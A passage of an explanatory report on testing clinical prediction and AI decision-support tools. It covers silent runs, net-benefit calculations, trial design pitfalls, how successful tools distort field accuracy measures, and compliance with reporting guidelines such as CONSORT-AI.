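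The live model used only 32 of the original 58 inputs because the hospital's real-time system could not handle them all. Two of the discarded inputs, including the procedure code, did not exist until after the operation, so the original model could not have been used live as tested. The live version also covered only inpatients at UCLA's larger hospital, who were sicker and more alike than the original patients. Wingert and colleagues attribute most of the drop to these changes and little of it to the passage of time.

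The model still ranked patients better than anaesthesiologists' routine rating of general health before surgery, which had an AUROC of 0.81. But few patients die after surgery, so at a threshold that identified 85% of the deaths, only 5.8% of flagged patients died.

Flagged patients appeared on a list that an anaesthesiologist was supposed to check during weekday shifts. In a survey, anaesthesiologists reported reviewing 260 cases and doing something extra in 35 of them, such as ordering another test. Deaths did not change significantly. If about 6% of flagged patients die, those 35 would have included about two deaths, so even perfect treatment would not have changed the hospital's death rate noticeably. Staff filled in the survey for only 9% of cases and may have acted on others without reporting it. Wingert and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show any clinical value, and that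 there is often no clear action that would save a patient at high risk of death.

### What the successes have in common

The mammography trial had four advantages that the surgical model mostly lacked. First, the software read a standard kind of image, which is complete as soon as the technician takes it. Second, after a suspicious result, the radiologist's obvious next step was to call the woman back for tests. Third, the software fitted into a reading that radiologists already did. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that adopting it mainly means connecting it to existing computer systems. Fourth, the trial measured cancers found and missed, which is very close to what the software predicts.

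At UCLA, many inputs were not available in time, the next step was often unclear, and staff had an extra list to check. The outcome measured was death, which depends on many things besides a warning before surgery.

Other trials fit parts of this pattern. In an Australian test of glaucoma software, general practices could obtain analyzable eye images from only 277 of 414 patients, so a third of them could not benefit however accurate the software was. Two trials aimed at finding undiagnosed heart failure suggest that a tool may work better when it uses a step already in ordinary care. In an American trial with 22,641 patients, software analyzed ECGs taken during ordinary care, and doctors could confirm a warning with an ultrasound scan. New diagnoses of a weakly pumping heart rose from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. In the British stethoscope trial, clinicians had to learn and use a new device,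 and diagnoses of heart failure did not increase.

A review by Ceccarelli and colleagues likewise found that the success of prediction and decision-support tools depended on how well they fitted into clinicians' work. Naye and colleagues' review found improvements for conditions with an established course of treatment, which suggests that a clear next step matters too.

But this pattern comes from a few cases, researchers noticed it after they knew the results, and it has exceptions. A Nigerian trial also gave clinicians an AI stethoscope, which roughly doubled the odds of detecting a weak heart in pregnant women and new mothers. AI Consult worked inside the ordinary patient record and gave specific advice, yet the Kenyan trial did not show that patients did better. The Taiwanese ECG alert reduced deaths, an outcome as distant from the prediction as the one at UCLA. It warned staff directly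 instead of adding names to a list, which may explain the difference, but the patients, hospitals and data differed too.

A hospital could test one of these explanations by randomly assigning staff to receive the same predictions either as a list or as direct alerts. If more patients in the alert group received useful treatment, the likely reason would be how the tool fitted into the staff's work, because its accuracy would be the same in both groups.

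## How should a tool be tested before full use, and when do field measurements mislead?

Before putting a decision tool into full use, a hospital should test it on recent records, run it without showing staff its output, pilot it with a few staff, and then measure outcomes in a randomized trial. Each step usually costs more than the one before, so finding faults early saves money. Once the tool is in full use, its accuracy becomes hard to measure, because staff who act on a correct warning may prevent the event that would have confirmed it.

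### Recent records

The first test should use records from after the training period and include every case in the order it arrived. Researchers often start instead with patients whose outcome they know and choose one moment before that outcome for the model to score.

Suppose a hospital admits a woman three times in a year, several months apart, and she dies during the third stay. A researcher working backwards from her death might use only the last stay, when she was very ill. A live tool would have to score her at all three, and a warning of death within a month would be wrong for the first two. Researchers who work backwards also tend to leave out patients who moved away or whose outcome is unclear, which a hospital using the tool can't do.

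A test on records collected after the training data can show whether patients or treatments have changed and whether the alarm threshold still suits them, but it can't reveal faults in the live data feed.

### Silent deployment

A silent run exposed a severe fault in a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) report in *The silent trial* that the model's AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original collection but 0.50 in a silent run on 523 kidneys in late 2020. In that run, the model flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

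The new patients were younger, and their blockages were more often on the right side. The team therefore gave the model each patient's age and whether the kidney was the left or right one, but the AUROC rose only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

The team had used the first silent run to work out the fix, so that run was no longer an independent test. They retrained the model and ran it silently on another 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91. It caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery but also flagged 46% of the others, so clinicians would still have had many false alarms.

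A silent run has to last long enough to include enough true cases. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within five points takes about 246 true cases, so a hospital with 50 a month would need about five months. A British team used the results of a silent run to choose a chest X-ray tool's settings and prepare the safety documents for its launch, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. But *High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 article, points out that a silent run can't show directly that a tool saves staff time.

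### Is the tool worth a pilot?

The silent run supplies the counts for a net-benefit calculation, which weighs true alarms against false ones:

net benefit = true positives/n − false positives/n × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the lowest risk at which staff would act. When p is 10%, each false alarm again has one-ninth the weight of a true one (0.10/0.90).

In the earlier example of a clinic with 10,000 patients, 200 of them ill, the tool raised 160 true alarms and 980 false ones:

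net benefit = 160/10,000 − 980/10,000 × 1/9 ≈ 0.0051

This is about 51 net true positives per 10,000 patients, equivalent to finding 51 ill patients with no false alarms. Acting on every patient would score −889 by the same formula.

The result depends heavily on p, even if the alarms stay the same.

| Risk at which staff would act | Weight of a false alarm | Net true positives per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
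| 5% | 1/19 | 108 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 51 |
| 14% | about 1/6 | about 0 |
| 20% | 1/4 | −85 |

The tool breaks even at 14% because that is its positive predictive value (160 of 1,140 alarms were correct). If staff would act only at a risk of 20% or higher, the clinic should raise the alarm threshold or do without the tool.

The clinic should also calculate the net benefit of its current practice. If nurses already identify 120 of the ill patients and wrongly suspect 300 others, their net benefit is 120 − 300/9, or about 87. Replacing their judgement with the tool would make care worse, although the tool might still help if used alongside them and it found patients they missed.

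The last step is to subtract running costs such as licence fees and maintenance. These don't include the staff time wasted on false alarms, which the choice of p should already reflect. Suppose running costs are $60,000 per 10,000 patients and the clinic values a net true positive at $2,000. The costs then equal the value of 30 net true positives, which reduces the net benefit from 51 to 21. If staff acted on only half the alarms, true and false alike, the net benefit before costs would fall from 51 to about 26. That is less than the 30 needed to cover the costs, so the clinic would be better off without the tool. The $2,000 also assumes that treatment helps, which the clinic can't learn from a silent run.

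### A pilot with staff

A small pilot can show how often staff act on the alarms. After 100 alarms, the clinic would know the share that staff act on to within about ten percentage points, though the margin would be wider if a few nurses received most of the alarms. Only about 14 of the 100 would be true alarms, which is far too few to measure an effect on health.

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for reporting small live studies, is also a useful list of what to record. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it in full. Researchers should report how they chose and trained the users, how often those users worked with the tool, and when and why they departed from its advice. They should also describe errors, changes to the workflow, and how users' performance changed with practice.

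The reasons for ignoring advice are particularly useful. If nurses ignore an alarm because they have just seen the patient, a clearer screen won't help. If they ignore it because it sounds during the shift handover, the clinic can change the timing. The pilot is the right time for such changes, because if the clinic keeps adjusting the tool during the randomized trial, the trial will measure a mixture of versions.

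### Choosing what to randomize

A trial that assigns individual patients needs the fewest people. It works well if the tool's output for one patient has little effect on the care of the next, as in the Swedish mammography trial.

A nurse who has learned from a tool's alarms may also watch the comparison patients more closely. This contamination gives the comparison group part of the benefit and shrinks the measured difference. If comparison patients get 30% of the benefit, the trial will measure only 70% of the effect, and detecting it will take about twice as many patients (1/0.7² ≈ 2).

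Assigning whole wards can also double the number of patients a trial needs, as in the earlier example with 100 patients per ward. But it prevents most of the contamination, whereas a larger trial that assigns individual patients would only measure the diluted effect more precisely. If the expected contamination is 5%, a trial that assigns individuals needs only 11% more patients and is usually the better choice.

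Researchers can also assign clinicians, as in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. Clinicians in the comparison group get no alarms to learn from, but they may still learn from colleagues or remember earlier use of the tool. Assigning whole hospitals avoids most of this problem, but with only three hospitals in each group, one unusual hospital can distort the result.

If a hospital has decided to introduce the tool everywhere but can't train everyone at once, it can choose the starting order at random. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Suppose four equally busy wards start one after another, death rates are falling everywhere for other reasons, and the tool does nothing. A simple comparison of death rates with and without the tool would still favor the tool, because patients treated with it were, on average, treated later.

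| Quarter | Wards using the tool | Death rate in every ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 4 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 2 of 4 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 3 of 4 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 4.2% |

The average death rate is 4.4% with the tool and 4.8% without it because most of the use came late, when the death rate was lower regardless of the tool. A useless tool would therefore seem to save four lives per 1,000 patients. Comparing wards within the same quarter removes this error, so the analysis of a staggered start must account for calendar time.

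### How success can look like failure

After the trial, the hospital has to check that the tool keeps working, but little has been published about doing this. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 peer-reviewed studies of how clinical AI was tested or overseen after development. Few monitored live use, and the live evidence came mostly from wealthy countries and leaned towards radiology. Hospitals and vendors may know more than they have published.

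The most basic problem with field measurements is that a useful tool changes the outcomes used to score it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The tool flags 200 patients, including 80 of the 100, and treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of those 80.

| | Silent run | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deteriorated | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged and did not deteriorate | 120 | 160 |
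| Not flagged and deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged and did not deteriorate | 780 | 780 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |

The tool works as before, but 40 correct warnings now count as false alarms. If treatment saved all 80 patients, both measures would fall to zero.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive formulas to correct the measures. In terms of patient counts, they are:

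true positive predictive value = measured value + prevented events / flagged patients = 0.20 + 40/200 = 0.40

true sensitivity = 1 − missed events / (recorded events + prevented events) = 1 − 20/(60 + 40) = 0.80

The 40 events prevented by treatment are hard to count because nobody can see what would have happened without it. Ansari and colleagues estimate this number from the change in how many patients receive treatment and from the treatment's effect. If the tool leads doctors to treat 200 more patients, and treatment lowers their average risk by 20 percentage points, it prevents 40 events. If the hospital mistakenly put the reduction at 10 points, it would calculate a positive predictive value of 30% and a sensitivity of 75%.

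In simulations, the corrected figures stayed close to the true values, while the uncorrected sensitivity was off by as much as 40% and the uncorrected positive predictive value by as much as 65%. A real hospital would have to estimate the treatment effect from patients whom doctors chose to treat, and it could never be certain it had accounted for all the doctors' reasons. The method also handles only one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit an alarm that updates every hour.

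### Missing results

Sometimes following a tool's advice means that the outcome it predicted is never measured. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) studied models that predict whether a blood test will be abnormal. If a model is confident either way, an alert suggests that the doctor skip the test. If the doctor agrees and cancels it, the hospital never learns whether the model was right. The remaining results come mostly from patients the model was unsure about.

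The team simulated this with real hospital records for three blood tests. When they used only the remaining results, the AUROC came out up to 20% too low. They warn that such an error could lead a hospital to abandon a successful tool.

Their remedy is to withhold a small random share of the alerts and give those cases extra weight. Suppose a model makes predictions about 2,000 tests. It is right on 950 of its 1,000 high-confidence predictions and 650 of its 1,000 low-confidence ones, so its true accuracy is 80%. The hospital withholds one in ten alerts, so it sees results for 100 of the high-confidence predictions, 95 of them right, and for all 1,000 low-confidence ones.

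unweighted accuracy = (95 + 650) / (100 + 1,000) = 68%

weighted accuracy = (95 × 10 + 650) / (100 × 10 + 1,000) = 80%

Each of the 100 results counts ten times because it represents ten confident predictions. In one set of simulations, Corbin and colleagues withheld 5% of alerts, which gives each result a weight of 20. In another, they varied the share from 1% to 99%. The weighted AUROC matched the true AUROC on average in both sets. The estimate becomes less precise as the share shrinks, because a few results account for most of the total weight. Audit experiments at online companies use random selection in a similar way.

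Ansari and colleagues object that withholding alerts may harm patients once a tool has become part of standard care. The objection is strong for a sepsis alarm with a proven benefit but much weaker for the blood-test alert, because a patient whose alert is withheld gets the test the doctor ordered.

Other causes of missing results distort different measures. In an artificial population where the true AUROC was 0.84, Corbin and colleagues measured 0.68 when they saw mostly hard cases and 0.91 when they saw mostly easy ones, but calibration stayed correct. When the outcome itself affected whether they saw it, AUROC stayed correct but calibration did not. For example, if a clinic reaches ill patients twice as often as healthy ones, the tool's measured positive predictive value will be too high, and the tool will appear to underestimate risk. A hospital therefore needs to know why results are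 missing before it decides which measures to trust.

### Retraining on altered records

Hospitals often retrain a model when its accuracy seems to fall, but retraining can make a good model worse. If doctors save many patients with a dangerous combination of symptoms, the records will show that such patients usually survive. A model trained on those records may then rate the next such patient as low-risk.

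Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They assumed that staff prevented 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted, then retrained it on the altered records. With the threshold always set to identify 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, so the model falsely flagged 73% of survivors instead of 56%. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Averaged over all rounds of retraining, specificity fell less, from 0.60 to 0.48.

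These figures may exaggerate the danger. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly rated as safe died of neglect. If 10% of patients would otherwise die, this adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, nearly as many as the model prevents. Vaid and colleagues say retraining can damage a model even without neglect. They also seem to have left altered outcomes in the data when they scored the retrained models, so part of the fall may be the same kind of measurement error as in the table above.

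Using one tool can also make a hospital's data less suitable for training another. In a second simulation, staff used a model that predicts kidney injury, which can lead to death. When they prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, the specificity of a model later trained to predict death fell from 0.63 to 0.54. Leaving out patients whose care had changed, or marking them in the data, helped only partly. Both remedies also require the hospital to record which predictions staff acted on. If the hospital withheld alerts for some patients at random, those patients' records would provide cleaner training data, though only a small amount.

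### Novelty, interference and short follow-up

A randomized trial avoids these problems if it compares patients' outcomes instead of the tool's accuracy, but it can still mislead. Its results can depend on which people and tasks are included, how long it runs, and any links between its groups. In METR's study, for example, developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

A novelty effect is a change in behaviour that fades as people get used to a tool. If a new shopping page raises clicks by 10% in the first week and by 2% in every later week, a two-week test will show a gain of 6%. In the Texas county that introduced risk scores, the changes in judges' decisions disappeared within about two months. Early results can also be too low. At Penda Health, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% later. Evaluators can detect both patterns by reporting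 the effect separately for each week or month of use.

Interference occurs when giving the tool to one person affects the outcome of another. Suppose a travel site has 100 rooms left and shows a new ranking to half its visitors. They book faster and take 55 rooms, which leaves 45 for the others. The new ranking gets 22% more bookings in the test, but if everyone had it, the site would still sell 100 rooms. The same can happen in a hospital if alarms draw an emergency team away from patients in the comparison group. Competition for rooms or staff makes a useful tool look stronger than it is, whereas contamination makes it look weaker. The site could reduce the problem by assigning whole cities or weeks to each ranking.

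A short trial can make earlier diagnoses look like additional ones. Suppose doctors would normally diagnose 100 cases of a disease a year in each group of a trial, and a tool brings every diagnosis forward by six months without finding any cases that doctors would have missed. In the first year, the group with the tool will have 150 diagnoses and the other group 100, a difference of 50%. After five years, the totals will be 550 and 500, a difference of 10%. Earlier treatment may still help these patients, but the trial would have to measure their health to show it.

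### Reporting guidelines

Readers can check for these problems only if researchers describe what they did. Three guidelines cover different stages of testing, and reviewers have measured how well published studies follow each.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updates an older guideline to cover machine learning. It applies to studies that develop or test a prediction model. Under the guideline, researchers should describe the patients, the outcome, the inputs, the full model and how they handled missing data. They should also report calibration and explain how users should handle poor-quality inputs.

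Compliance with the guideline varies widely. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, a 2026 review, found that machine-learning studies followed 28% of it on average. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a 2025 review of studies of people with cancer, found an average of 60%. Many of these studies probably appeared before the guideline, and the two review teams may have scored compliance differently.

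Items that studies leave unreported can matter more than the average. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review, covered 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care. AUROC was available for 64 of them, but only 38 reported calibration and 37 assessed clinical usefulness, such as net benefit. Three tested a model prospectively.

Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues checked 19 studies of glaucoma software against the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline. The studies reported 85% of the general items but only 30% of the AI-specific ones. This comparison is rather harsh, because nine of the studies predate the guideline. Many also seem to have tested only diagnostic accuracy, so they would have had no staff response to describe.

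CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the general guideline for reporting randomized trials. Researchers should state which version of the software they used, how they chose its inputs and handled bad ones, how its output affected decisions, and what errors it made. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 trials. The median trial complied with 90% of all items, but only 20% of trials stated the software version and 42% explained whether others could access the tool or its code.

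Newer trials of generative AI, mostly language models, scored much lower on compliance, but the scoring was stricter, so the lower scores don't show that reporting got worse. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports of 73 trials. Only 23% of the reports fully stated the version, 36.5% fully reported the analysis of errors, and none fully explained how the researchers handled poor-quality inputs. Martindale and colleagues had found 63% compliance on that last item, but they counted "not applicable" as compliance, while Ko and colleagues required an answer to every part of an item.

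Both reviews found that few trials identify the software version, which is a serious gap because companies often replace language models. A hospital that reads about a successful trial may not know whether it can still buy the tool the researchers tested. Ko and colleagues add that CONSORT-AI has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers give a language model. Two trials could give the same model different instructions and get different results, and both could comply with the guideline without reporting those instructions.

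Journals could probably improve reporting by enforcing the guidelines. Of the 52 journals in the review by Martindale and colleagues, 28 required authors to follow the general trial guideline, but only two required CONSORT-AI. The two trials in those journals complied fully. Two trials are too few to prove that the requirement caused this, and careful researchers may have chosen stricter journals. Across the review, median compliance was 96% in trials whose authors said they had used CONSORT-AI and 84% in those that mentioned no guideline.
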